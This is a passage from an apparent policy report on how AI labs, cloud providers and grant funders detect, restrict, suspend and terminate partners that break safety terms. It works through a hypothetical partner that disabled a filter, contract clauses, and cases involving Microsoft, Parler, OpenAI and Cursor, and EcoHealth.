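Much of this thinking goes back to *Deployment Corrections*. O'Brien and colleagues borrowed its four-stage structure from cybersecurity, where companies plan their response to a break-in before one happens. In the *preparation* stage, a developer works out what could go wrong, sets the thresholds for acting, decides who may act, and agrees with customers on what they will use if the model becomes unavailable. During *monitoring*, it looks for signs that a threshold has been crossed and sorts real incidents from false alarms. During *execution*, it first contains the harm, for instance by disabling an account, and then fixes the cause, which may mean changing the model. In the *follow-up*, it tests the repair, decides whether to restore access, and works out why it missed the problem.

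O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for gentle responses, such as filtering the model's answers, and a high one for shutdown. The earlier arithmetic on Tarnbrook also justified screening on much weaker evidence than suspension. O'Brien and colleagues would automate some responses, because a filter has to block a dangerous answer before the user reads it. They also want a person to have the authority to act in unforeseen situations, even if no threshold has been reached.

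They also suggest keeping an *allowlist*, a list of trusted customers who keep their access when the developer restricts everyone else's. In one invented case, a company raises the hourly limit on its model, and journalists discover that people are using the extra capacity to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers such as emergency services, and lifts it months later, after identifying the attackers. In another case, the company decides against an allowlist because attackers could hack into the trusted accounts. For Tarnbrook, an allowlist of hospital pharmacies would protect the customers who most need the assistant, if the lab can tell which questions come from them.

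Even with these tools, a developer may hesitate to restrict access. Besides breaking applications and losing customers, it risks its reputation, and it may face legal claims if its contracts didn't reserve the right to impose restrictions. O'Brien and colleagues add that a cautious developer can't count on its competitors to be equally cautious. It may also expect openly released models to catch up, which would eventually make its restriction pointless. To reduce these problems, O'Brien and colleagues propose substitute models, credits for lost service, and contracts that exempt safety restrictions from promises about availability.

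Most of these drawbacks are smaller when the lab restricts a single partner. But a lab that fears losing Tarnbrook's business to a rival will be tempted to choose whichever measure Tarnbrook objects to least, such as extra logging.

### Clarification before suspension at Google Cloud

Google Cloud has since published a procedure for suspected abuse of the AI models it hosts. According to its abuse-monitoring page as of November 2026, automated classifiers look for suspicious activity. For most of its own models, Google may then store the customer's prompts for up to 90 days. Authorised employees may read the flagged prompts and ask the customer for clarification. If the customer doesn't deal with the problem, or if the abuse is severe or repeated, Google may suspend or terminate access.

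Asking the customer a question first takes little effort and can clear up many false alarms, such as when a security firm was testing its own defences. But Google mentions no step between the question and suspension, although a suspension may cover either its AI platform or its cloud services more widely. Its staff may well use narrower measures in practice, but a customer who reads the page can't count on them.

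Google varies how closely it monitors customers based on the model they use, not their record. For a group of powerful Anthropic and OpenAI models that it calls "Advanced AI", it normally stores every prompt and response for up to 30 days. Customers must accept additional safety terms for each project before they can use these models. Google therefore has recent records to consult if abuse occurs, and it could presumably withdraw the models from a single project.

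By default, Google exempts customers that have signed a Master Agreement from human review when they use Google's own models. Large companies are more likely than small ones to have such an agreement, so Google may look least closely at some of the customers that could do the most harm. The exemption is contractual, and Google could change it without developing new technology.

### What a cloud provider can see

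Google can log prompts because it runs these models as a service. A provider that only rents out computers has little more than the billing and hardware records that Heim and colleagues describe, which don't show a model's responses to users.

Suppose a customer runs ten jobs on rented chips, and one of them serves a model stripped of its safeguards. The provider can tell that three of the jobs are answering users' questions, but not which of the three is dangerous, so it has to stop all three to be sure. If each job is worth 10 units a week to the customer, the customer loses 30 units a week under this restriction. It would lose 10 if the provider could stop only the dangerous job, and 100 if the provider closed the account. The restriction is still much better than closure, but it also stops two harmless services.

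A customer might also disguise one kind of job as another, which Heim and colleagues listed as an unsolved problem in 2024. They hoped that *confidential computing*, which shields data even while a chip is processing it, would one day let customers prove that they had run a required safety test without revealing anything else. O'Brien and colleagues proposed identity checks for customers that rent a lot of computing power, such as new customers renting more than 1,000 chips for three months. They also wanted law enforcement to have a direct line for alerting providers. Identity checks would help a provider find the person responsible, and a good tip from the police might help it work out which job to stop.

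### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025, the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Sources in the unit described its ambition as "a million calls an hour", according to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a reprint of the Guardian's later coverage. The recordings took up as much as 8,000 terabytes in a Dutch data centre.

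In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it and an outside firm had reviewed the Israeli military's use of its products and found no evidence that the defence ministry had broken the company's terms. It acknowledged that it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry ran on other companies' clouds. On 15 August it announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling, because the new allegations were more precise and its standard terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians.

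In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees on 25 September that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report. The evidence included the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. The reviewers hadn't opened the ministry's files, because Microsoft doesn't look at customers' content in this kind of investigation, and had relied on the company's own accounts, documents, emails and messages. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft couldn't obtain because of its privacy commitments.

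Microsoft disabled specified subscriptions held by Israel's Ministry of Defense, including particular storage and AI services, but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. This was in effect a restriction, because the ministry remained a customer, though newspapers called it a termination and Microsoft later called it a suspension. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, released in 2026, confirms that the company still supplied the ministry with software, cloud storage and AI services such as translation. Microsoft had also given the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms.

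The restriction probably came too late to interrupt the surveillance. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August report, but Microsoft didn't disable the services until 50 days after it. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to put the recordings on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to its request for comment. Berger (2025), in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*, cites Israeli news reports in which military officials said that the unit had expected the move, had backed up its data and had lost no operational capability. A senior defence source gave The Jerusalem Post a similar account. Unnamed officials have good reason to play down the damage, but the timing makes their account believable.

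Temporarily blocking transfers out of the data centre might have kept the recordings in place while Covington investigated. It would also have denied a customer control of its own data based on a newspaper report, and left Microsoft storing recordings that its terms prohibited.

Human rights groups thought the measure too narrow. Human Rights Watch called it an important first step in *Israel/Palestine* (2025), but joined other groups in urging Microsoft to re-examine all its contracts with Israeli authorities and, if it found any service that contributed to abuses, to suspend that service and end the relationship. Access Now complained in its *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud* that Microsoft had not disclosed which services it had suspended and which remained active.

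Ari Hoffnung, who runs the Jewish investor network JLens, attacked the decision from the other side. In the Ynetnews opinion piece *Microsoft pulls the plug on Israel—and shoots itself in the foot*, he accepted that Microsoft may enforce its terms, but thought it had given in to activists and singled out Israel while still serving governments with bad human rights records. He also warned that customers would now trust Microsoft less, because they buy cloud services expecting them to stay available. Hoffnung wanted the company to disclose how it monitors governments and where else it has disabled services.

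Both sides therefore wanted more disclosure, which Microsoft could have provided without looking at customer files. When an enforcer doesn't reveal what it has switched off, outsiders can't tell a carefully chosen restriction from a token one. Berger also asks where such a restriction should end. He asks whether Microsoft should also worry about the unit's use of Word, Excel and Windows if it objects to the surveillance itself, and not only to storing the recordings.

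In its 2026 summary, Microsoft promises stricter reviews before national-security contracts, a closer look at employees' security clearances, regular policy reviews, more guidance for staff and a channel for anonymous concerns. These changes may bring internal warnings sooner, but they don't let Microsoft see what a customer stores, so it may again depend on employees or journalists to find out.

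The ministry has meanwhile become less dependent on Microsoft, which now has less to withhold if it discovers another violation. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026), citing the Israeli newspaper Globes, reports that defence units had moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google, and that the ministry wanted a smaller Microsoft contract from the end of 2026. Some of this work might have moved anyway, because Amazon and Google had already agreed to build data centres in Israel for a government cloud programme.

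### Weights, resellers and other suppliers

Once a partner has the model's weights on its own servers, the lab can't apply most of the measures in the table itself. It can still withhold new models and technical help. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that labs require such partners to carry out any correction the lab decides on. This requirement gives the lab a legal claim, but a partner that has ignored one safety term may ignore this one too.

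Resellers, which buy access from a lab and sell it to others, cause a different problem. Suppose a reseller sends the questions of 400 customers through one API key, and one customer keeps asking for poison recipes. The lab can see the questions but not who is asking, so it must filter or restrict all 400 customers, or rely on the reseller to find the one responsible. The reseller earns money from that customer, so it may not look very hard. If the reseller attached a permanent code to each customer's questions, the lab could block one customer without learning its name. But a deployer that the lab has already restricted might return through a reseller, and the code alone would not reveal who it was.

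When a reseller hosts a lab's model, the lab may not see even the users' questions. Google Cloud offers Anthropic's Claude models to its customers, and Anthropic requires anyone who uses Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 there to share data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. This gives Anthropic much of the information it would have if it ran the models on its own servers.

Partners can also move the restricted work elsewhere and keep the rest of the contract, as Unit 8200 apparently did, so a narrow restriction can be a weaker incentive than a broad one. Suppose it would cost Tarnbrook 5 units to restore the filter, 20 to move its whole business to another lab, and 3 to move only the farm product. If the lab threatens to cut off all service, Tarnbrook restores the filter. If the lab shuts down only the farm product, Tarnbrook moves it to a rival and runs it there without a filter, while the hospitals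 keep using the first lab's model.

The lab could prevent this by making the hospitals' access depend on the safety of the farm product, wherever it runs. It could check with the same test questions, which work with any lab's model. Microsoft had no such test, because nobody outside Unit 8200 can query its archive. O'Brien and colleagues also want developers to tell one another about incidents, within the limits of antitrust law. A rival lab would then know about the missing filter before it accepted Tarnbrook as a customer, and could ask for proof that the filter was back on.

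## Contract terms for warning, cure, suspension and termination

The contract needs to authorize most of these measures, because a lab that shuts down Tarnbrook's farm product without having reserved that right may itself be in breach. The lawyers who draft the contract therefore decide much of the response before any violation happens.

### Clauses that make escalation possible

The table gives a version of each clause that would suit Tarnbrook. A funder can write most of them into its grant conditions.

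| Clause | Example for Tarnbrook | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety duty | Run every answer through the filter | The two sides argue over whether Tarnbrook did anything wrong |
| Incident notice | Report a lapse within 24 hours | Tarnbrook can keep quiet without breaking a rule |
| Audit | Open the logs on two days' notice | The lab has to take Tarnbrook's word |
| Cure period | Repair the breach within a set time | A fault that takes an afternoon to fix can end the contract |
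| Suspension right | The lab may stop all or part of the service at once | The hazard can last as long as the cure period |
| Material breach | A list of breaches that justify termination | The lab risks a lawsuit whenever it terminates |
| Agreed damages | A fixed sum for each month without the filter | The lab must prove a loss, which may be close to nil |
| Change of control | The lab may leave if Tarnbrook gets a new owner | The lab has to supply whoever buys Tarnbrook |
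| Duties passed on | Tarnbrook's customers accept the same rules | Tarnbrook may have no right to cut off a customer who breaks them |
| Wind-down | Hospitals keep screened access for a set period | Hospitals lose the assistant overnight |
| Reinstatement | Written conditions for getting access back | Tarnbrook negotiates its return with the sales staff |

A duty to use "appropriate safeguards" would let Tarnbrook argue that a warning label was enough. A duty to run one named filter is easier to enforce, but it goes out of date when a better filter appears. Companies often deal with this by putting the detailed rules in a separate policy that they can update. OpenAI announced the latest version of its *Usage policies* (2026) on 21 October, and it took effect on 20 November. According to OpenAI's *We’re updating our Usage Policies* (2026), anything a customer's own agreement expressly permits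 remains permitted. A large partner can therefore keep an old exception after the rules tighten for everyone else. OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026), a separate document for its suppliers, sets out the safeguards that subcontractors must apply to every system that handles confidential data.

An incident-notice clause should specify whose knowledge starts the notice period. If the 24 hours begin only when a director finds out, Tarnbrook's engineers could stay silent for eleven weeks without the company breaching the clause. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require customers to report a compromised account promptly, but do not require them to report their own violations. Customers must also cooperate with reasonable requests for information about how they use the service. This is weaker than a right to audit, because Tarnbrook would choose which logs to send.

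The usual cure period is 30 days, which Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business AWS (2026) and ordinary software companies such as SUSE all use. That period suits a late payment better than a missing poison filter. In the earlier example, the unfiltered assistant did 20 units of harm a day, so a lab that could do nothing for 30 days might allow 600 units. Screening the traffic for that time would mean a loss of 30 units, and a full suspension 360. The lab therefore needs a right to suspend access during the cure period. It should be able to suspend any part of the service, as Anthropic and AWS can, because a right to suspend only the whole service would rule out most restrictions.

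The contract can also set different cure periods for different breaches. It might allow 30 days for a late compliance report, two days for a missing filter and none for a false statement, which Tarnbrook cannot make true afterwards. If every breach had a 30-day cure period, Tarnbrook could switch the filter off, wait for a notice, restore the filter on the 29th day and then switch it off again. The lab can prevent this by allowing no cure period for a second identical breach within a year.

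Small breaches need a similar rule. One late report rarely justifies termination, but a contract can treat three late reports in a year as a material breach, which gives Tarnbrook a reason to take the first warning seriously. Warnings can also weaken the lab's legal position, because a company that repeatedly tolerates a breach may lose the right to object to it. Contracts therefore usually provide that a delay in enforcing a right doesn't waive it. Anthropic's terms include such a clause.

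Some consequences need no decision by the enforcer. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), the company generally protects its API customers against claims that the model's output infringes somebody's intellectual property, but a customer that disabled OpenAI's filtering or safety features can lose this protection. That loss might worry a publisher but would hardly worry Tarnbrook, whose unfiltered answers are much more likely to lead to a poisoning than to a copyright claim.

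Anthropic and AWS both prohibit customers from transferring their contracts without the provider's consent. This restriction usually doesn't apply when someone buys the customer's shares, because the customer is still the same legal company. To end the contract after such a takeover, a lab needs either a change-of-control clause or a general right to terminate.

AWS makes its customers responsible for what their users do, and requires them to suspend a user as soon as they learn of a violation. Under a May 2025 services agreement, OpenAI could ask a customer to suspend a user, and could suspend the user itself if the customer was slow. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has also required prior approval for services that give other people direct access to its models, so it should at least know who its resellers are.

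Customers who buy through a reseller may hear about a suspension late. Law Insider's *AWS Services Interruption Sample Clauses* reproduces a contract under which AWS tells only the reseller, who must then tell the customers. If the reseller is slow, a hospital may lose service without knowing why.

With 30 days' notice, AWS can disable a company that sells software on its marketplace, but the seller must normally serve existing subscribers for at least another 90 days, on terms no worse than before. A lab could arrange something similar for the hospitals, as long as its own filter kept their answers safe. AWS's cloud customers normally have 30 days after their contract ends to retrieve their data, but not if AWS terminated the contract for a breach. If Tarnbrook stored the pharmacies' records with AWS, the pharmacies could lose those records over a violation they knew nothing about.

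### A timeline for one breach

Suppose Tarnbrook's contract contains all these clauses, with the usual 30-day cure period.

| Day | What happens | Clause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The lab finds the dangerous answer in its records, copies them and starts screening Tarnbrook's traffic | Suspension right, used in part |
| 1 | The lab tells Tarnbrook what it found, and asks it to keep its logs and reply within two days | Audit |
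| 3 | Tarnbrook admits that its engineers switched the filter off | Incident notice, already breached |
| 4 | The lab sends a formal notice, and the cure period starts | Material breach, cure period |
| 10 | Tarnbrook reports a repair, but a test question gets an unfiltered answer | Audit |
| 11 | The lab shuts down the farm product, while the hospitals keep screened access | Suspension right |
| 20 | An outside engineer reports on why the filter was off | Audit |
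| 29 | The lab sends 60 test questions and gets no unfiltered answers | Audit |
| 34 | The cure period ends, and the lab decides to continue the contract | Material breach |
| 35 | The farm product returns at a quarter of its earlier traffic | Reinstatement |
| 60 | Full access resumes, and six months of probation begin | Reinstatement |

The notice on day 4 has to identify the violation and describe how to cure it. Anthropic's terms, for instance, require a notice to detail the nature of the breach. If the lab had cited only "safety concerns", Tarnbrook could later argue that the 30 days never started. The notice should also mention the false monthly statements, or Tarnbrook may claim that restoring the filter has settled everything.

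On day 10 Tarnbrook had restored the filter for only nine tenths of its traffic. If the lab had accepted the report without testing it, it might have lifted the screening that day. The stricter test on day 29 uses 60 questions, which would have about a 95 per cent chance of revealing a filter that still missed 5 per cent of the traffic, assuming that the model itself refused none of them. If Tarnbrook had failed this test, the lab could have terminated the contract on day 34 and kept the hospitals on screened access until day 60 to give them time to find another supplier.

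The lab should know why the filter was off before restoring the farm product. Suppose the outside engineer finds that managers had set a response-time target the product couldn't meet with the filter running, and that the employee who signed the monthly statements never checked them. If Tarnbrook turned the filter back on but kept the target, its engineers would have the same reason to switch it off again. The lab can therefore make reinstatement conditional on a new target and a director's signature on the statements.

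Probation is meant to keep Tarnbrook careful after the threat has passed, because Gap's researchers expected most factories to stop improving once they had passed an audit. The lab might send five test questions a week. If Tarnbrook switched the filter off again for a tenth of its traffic, the lab would have about a 41 per cent chance of noticing within a week, and a much better chance within a month. If Tarnbrook repeated the violation during probation, the lab would terminate the contract without another cure period. The lab also has to set an end date, because a partner that can never recover its standing gains little by behaving well.

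### What the published terms allow

Published terms give the provider much more discretion than it uses in this timeline. The table entries marked "2025" come from OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks companies' terms, the current version is dated 1 January 2026. The site's machine-written summary lists three grounds for suspension: a legal requirement, a violation, and the need to prevent harm. OpenAI's main powers therefore appear similar to those in the 2025 agreement.

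| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it may cut access | It reasonably believes this necessary for protection | It reasonably believes a customer is violating its terms | It reasonably finds a material breach or a security risk |
| Notice of suspension | Reasonable efforts to warn beforehand (2025) | Reasonable efforts, at no set time | Needed, but suspension can follow at once |
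| Time to cure before termination for breach | 30 days (2025) | 30 days | 30 days, or none if nobody can remedy the problem |
| Ending the contract without a breach | At renewal (2025) | 30 days' notice | 30 days' notice |
| Restoring access | Promptly, once it verifies the repair (2025) | As soon as reasonably possible after the cure | No stated duty |
| Appeal | Available for policy enforcement | None in these terms | None in this agreement |

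All three companies can act on a reasonable belief or finding, without proving a violation to anyone else. This standard is sensible for an interim measure, which has to be fast, but it also covers a suspension that lasts for months, and none of the terms sets a maximum length. A customer therefore can't tell from the contract whether a suspension is a precaution or a punishment.

In its *Business Terms*, since replaced, OpenAI promised to make reasonable efforts to let customers resolve a problem before it suspended or terminated their service. By May 2025 it promised only to try to notify them before a suspension. It also agreed in 2025 to make reasonable efforts to keep a suspension narrow, but only in what it called a security emergency.

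The cure period also protects customers less than it seems to. Anthropic and AWS can each end a contract without cause on 30 days' notice, so a provider that doubts it can prove a breach can terminate anyway. Tarnbrook could prevent a termination for breach by restoring the filter in time, but not a termination without cause. It may be worthwhile for a large partner to negotiate the removal of this right, or at least a longer notice period.

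In its usage policies, OpenAI invites appeals against mistaken enforcement and promises to "work to make things right", but doesn't say who decides appeals or by when. An Anthropic customer with a dispute must first spend up to 45 days on informal talks, and a start-up that sells only one product may close before it can go to arbitration. The arbitration takes place in Dublin for customers based in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, and in San Francisco for all others.

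A customer that wins a dispute over a suspension might still recover little. Anthropic accepts no liability for what a customer loses through a suspension. For most other claims, it excludes lost profits and limits damages to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. If Tarnbrook paid the lab $1 million a year under the same terms and lost $5 million in business because of a mistaken suspension, it would probably recover nothing. OpenAI in 2025 and AWS in 2026 used similar limits. These limits reduce a provider's financial risk when it acts quickly on uncertain evidence, which is useful in an emergency, but they also leave it with little financial reason to check for mistakes.

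### Parler and the thirty days

A suspended customer can ask a court for an urgent order to restore the service. Parler, a social network popular with the American far right, did this in January 2021. Amazon Web Services stopped hosting the site on 11 January, five days after the attack on the US Capitol. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Dead end for Parler Judge denies restoration on Amazon*, Amazon called the suspension a "last resort" and said Parler had been unwilling and unable to remove posts calling for the torture and assassination of politicians and technology executives.

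Parler argued that AWS had broken their contract. One clause allowed either side to terminate if the other left a material breach uncured for 30 days, and AWS had not given Parler that time. AWS replied that it had suspended Parler without terminating the contract.

In *Parler LLC v. Amazon Web Services Inc* (2021), Judge Barbara Rothstein of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington refused to order AWS to restore Parler's site. She found that Parler had failed to show it was likely to win on any of its three claims. Techdirt's *Judge Easily Rejects Parler's Demands To Have Amazon Reinstate Parler* quotes her noting that Parler had not denied hosting content that violated the terms. She also read the clauses that Parler's lawyers had passed over, which let AWS suspend a customer immediately for a breach and terminate immediately whenever it had the right to suspend,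 so it didn't have to wait 30 days to do either.

The ruling was provisional. Rothstein did not dismiss Parler's claims, but she never made a final ruling on the contract because Parler withdrew the federal case that March and sued in a state court. Still, the case illustrates the limits of a cure period. It restricts termination under one clause, and a provider with a separate right to suspend can take the partner offline on the first day.

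AWS has since narrowed its powers a little. Under the 2026 agreement, it can suspend a customer for a breach only if the breach is material. It can then terminate immediately only if nobody can remedy the problem or if the problem has lasted 30 days after the suspension. A customer in Parler's position would now have a better chance of keeping its contract, but it would still spend those 30 days offline. A partner that can't survive a suspension that long needs limits on suspension, such as a maximum length or a duty on the provider to leave unaffected services running.

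In the blog post *Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, law professor Eric Goldman acknowledged the concern about a powerful host removing a customer for apparently political reasons. He didn't share it, because AWS faced legal and commercial risks once it knew that people were using its service to incite violence. The American law that shields companies from liability for what their users post does not protect them from federal criminal charges.

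### Limits on termination and penalties

If the contract doesn't say when a breach justifies termination, the enforcer has to show that the breach was serious enough under general contract law. An English court may ask whether the breach deprived the injured side of substantially the whole benefit of the contract, a test from a 1962 shipping case. American courts weigh factors such as how much the injured side lost, whether money could make up for it, how much the breaching side would lose from termination, whether that side was likely to cure the breach, and whether it had acted in good faith.

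Tarnbrook could make a reasonable case under either test. The lab received every payment on time, nobody has found any harm, and an engineer can restore the filter in an afternoon. The false monthly statements would count heavily against Tarnbrook in America, where good faith is one factor. The outcome in England is harder to predict. A lab that terminates and then loses this argument has itself broken the contract, which is a strong reason for the contract to list false statements and disabled safeguards as grounds for termination.

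Courts also limit agreed damages. The enforcer can usually collect a fixed sum that compensates it for a breach or protects a legitimate interest, but not one that mainly punishes. In *ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015), the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a free car park because it was proportionate to the operator's legitimate interest in keeping spaces free. California law governs Anthropic's contracts with most customers outside Europe. California courts uphold a sum in a commercial contract unless it was unreasonable when the parties agreed to it, and they compare the sum with the harm the parties could have expected. Irish law governs Anthropic's European contracts. Ireland's Court of Appeal held in 2018 that it was still bound by an older test, under which the sum must be a genuine estimate of the loss.

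These rules can conflict with deterrence. The filter costs Tarnbrook $50,000 a month in lost business. If the lab has a 15 per cent chance of detecting each month without the filter, the agreed damages would have to exceed about $333,000 a month to make the violation unprofitable. If the lab's own expected loss is $80,000 a month, mostly for staff and screening, a Californian or Irish court might well refuse to enforce damages about four times that loss. An English court might be more willing to enforce them if the lab could show a legitimate interest in preventing poisonings.

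If the lab raised its chance of detection to 70 per cent, a sum of about $72,000 would be enough to deter the partner, and this is less than the lab's expected loss. Better detection therefore makes it easier to set a sum that deters the partner and that a court would enforce. Suspension is less affected by this problem because the rule against penalties mainly concerns payments.

In the European Union, some partners are also entitled to reasons. Under the platform-to-business regulation, which has applied since July 2020, an online marketplace or app store that restricts or suspends a business must give it a statement of reasons by the time the measure takes effect. A platform that ends the whole service must normally give its reasons at least 30 days in advance, unless the law requires it to act sooner or the business has repeatedly broken the terms. The platform must also let the business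 clarify the facts through an internal complaints process, and must reinstate it without undue delay if the platform then reverses its decision.

The regulation covers services through which businesses offer goods or services to consumers. It probably doesn't cover a lab that sells model access to Tarnbrook, or a provider that rents out computers. It is more likely to cover a lab's own app store. OpenAI's service terms allow it to remove any GPT, a customised version of ChatGPT that a user has built and shared, "at any time for any reason without notice". If the regulation covered OpenAI's store for GPTs, a European business that used the store to reach consumers would still be entitled to reasons for a removal.

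In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation because newer laws on digital platforms overlap with much of it, though the proposal would keep some provisions for several more years. The repeal takes effect only if the European Parliament and the member states adopt it, so a partner should check its status before relying on these rights.

### OpenAI and Cursor

An enforcer may want to end a partnership before the partner has broken any rule. Cursor is a code editor that lets programmers use models from several AI companies. On 14 August 2026, Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which had already absorbed his AI company xAI and its Grok models, bought Cursor for $60 billion. On 28 August, OpenAI notified SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying Cursor with its models, and proposed to shut off access on 12 November.

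According to *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of control. OpenAI terminated the contract with 76 days' notice, the longest the contract provided. Existing models stayed available during the notice period, but Cursor would immediately stop getting new ones, including the forthcoming Astra.

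OpenAI described nearly four years of good relations with Cursor's team and did not accuse Cursor of anything. Its complaint was about Twitter and xAI, which now also belong to Cursor's new owner, SpaceX. OpenAI claimed that Twitter had broken a contract with it after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI concluded that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms.

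This was a prediction based on past breaches by related companies, and there is a reasonable argument for acting on such a prediction. If OpenAI had waited for Cursor to commit a violation, its right to cancel might have expired. And if SpaceX had used OpenAI's models to help train Grok, OpenAI could not have removed what Grok had learned. But the usual warning and cure period would not have helped Cursor, which had no violation of its own to fix and could not repair what Twitter had done years earlier.

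Rivalry is another possible explanation. SpaceX's Grok models compete with OpenAI's, and OpenAI sells its own coding tool, Codex. Musk had also sued OpenAI for $150 billion and lost in May. Rivals had used such terms against each other before. Notebookcheck's *Anthropic cuts OpenAI’s Claude API access over alleged terms-of-service breach* describes how Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to its Claude models over an alleged breach.

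The threat was also weaker than it looked. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that Cursor already offered Grok 4.5, which it had released with SpaceX's AI unit in July. Anthropic also offered Cursor more capacity, which would have softened the loss of OpenAI's models. European law gave Cursor little help, however, because the EU's rules on switching cloud providers protect customers who leave a provider but not those whose provider drops them (Constantin, 2026).

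OpenAI never carried out the shutoff. On 12 November, it extended Cursor's access instead. On 2 December, it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the editor Grok Build. According to Reuters (2026), the agreement includes stronger protections on how OpenAI's models and their outputs can be used, and improvements to OpenAI's own safeguards. Grok Build can now offer the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI said technical progress by both companies made the agreement possible.

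This outcome fits OpenAI's stated reason fairly well. OpenAI had worried about how SpaceX would use its technology, and it supplied more capable models than before after obtaining stronger protections on that point. But the outcome would also fit OpenAI using the threat of a shutoff to negotiate a better commercial deal. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers could have kept using OpenAI's models in the editor after the shutoff by entering their own API keys. Some of the models' output would then still have passed through software that SpaceX owned, which counts somewhat against the safety explanation.

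Safety and commercial motives are hard to separate, because a ban on training rival models serves both. In the usage policies that took effect on 20 November, OpenAI tells customers not to use its models or their outputs to train substitutes, on the grounds that a model trained on another model's output can pick up its abilities without its safeguards. This is a real danger, but the rule also protects OpenAI's market, even from rivals that are careful about safety.

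The companies have not published the price or the text of the new protections, so outsiders can't tell how OpenAI would detect a violation, whether SpaceX would have time to cure it, or what would happen if it didn't. Other partners may conclude from the extension that OpenAI's deadlines are negotiable. They will also have seen OpenAI carry out the milder measure by withholding new models from Cursor for about three months during negotiations.

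## How funders respond to violations by grantees

OpenAI and SpaceX settled their dispute in private and published very little about it. A US government agency that funds research has less freedom, because federal rules list the measures it may take against a grantee and require it to hear objections. These rules describe a graduated response, but in one well-documented safety case, an agency went from a narrow restriction to termination in five days and then had to withdraw the termination, and it took almost five years to reach a debarment.

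### What federal grant rules allow

An agency's mildest measure is a *specific condition*, an extra requirement for a grantee that has fallen short. The agency can ask for more detailed financial reports, monitor the project more closely, or hold back the next phase until the grantee shows that the last one went well. Before imposing a condition, the agency must tell the grantee what the condition is, why it applies, how and by when to get it removed, and how to ask for reconsideration.

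The main rule is *§ 200.339 Remedies for noncompliance* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. It lets an agency use stronger measures once the agency determines that imposing specific conditions on the grant cannot remedy the violation.

| Measure | What the agency does | How the grantee can object |
|---|---|---|
| Specific condition | Adds reports, monitoring or approvals | Asks for reconsideration |
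| Withheld payment | Holds money until the grantee corrects the fault | Submits information against the measure |
| Disallowed cost | Refuses to cover the activity in violation | Submits information against the measure |
| Suspension or termination of the grant | Stops part or all of it | Submits information, and can use any hearing or appeal the law provides |
| No further funds | Refuses continued funding or a new award for the project | Submits information against the measure |
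| Debarment | Excludes the grantee from federal grants and contracts | Has 30 days to contest the proposal |

The rule puts specific conditions first but sets no order among the other measures. The agency decides whether a condition would work, so it can terminate a grant without trying one if it can defend that judgement. Under the eCFR's *§ 200.342 Opportunities to object, hearings, and appeals*, the agency must let the grantee object when the agency starts a measure, but the money may already have stopped by then. A research group with two months' savings could lose its staff before it wins its appeal.

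The eCFR's *§ 200.340 Termination* requires an agency that terminates a grant for a material failure to comply to record this in SAM.gov, a federal database. To protect the grantee's reputation, the agency must wait until the grantee has exhausted its appeals or has let 30 days pass without saying it will appeal, and must correct any error within three business days of learning of it. The agency doesn't have to report a termination made for another reason, such as a change in its priorities. An agency might give such a reason to avoid an argument about fault, and the next funder would then not learn about the violation.

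### EcoHealth Alliance: a safety term that nobody checked

In 2014, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) began paying EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, to study the risk that bat coronaviruses would infect people. EcoHealth passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. In 2016, NIH asked whether the project included *gain-of-function* research, which can make a virus more dangerous or more transmissible. The government had stopped funding such work on coronaviruses like those behind SARS and MERS.

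According to the *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025) from HHS, NIH's parent department, EcoHealth replied that its laboratory-made viruses were very unlikely to be dangerous. NIH accepted this but added a safety term. If any of the viruses grew more than ten times as well as the strain it came from, EcoHealth had to stop the experiments with it and tell NIH.

This restriction was good because it let the research continue and set a threshold that a laboratory could measure. NIH then handled it carelessly. It left the restriction out of the 2017 award by mistake, and the version it restored in 2018 required EcoHealth to notify NIH "immediately" but no longer to stop the experiments.

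EcoHealth did not submit its progress report for the year to May 2019 by the September deadline. In *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor Awards and Subawards* (2023), the HHS Office of Inspector General, the department's internal auditor, found that NIH should have followed up within 30 days but took almost two years. It also found no evidence that NIH had clearly defined how and when EcoHealth should give immediate notice. NIH was too lenient at this stage, when a reminder would have taken almost no effort.

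### Termination and suspension in 2020

On 19 April 2020, NIH told EcoHealth to stop sending money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology while NIH reviewed allegations that the institute had released the virus that causes Covid-19. EcoHealth agreed two days later. This was a proportionate interim measure because it stopped the funding that caused concern and left the rest of the project alone.

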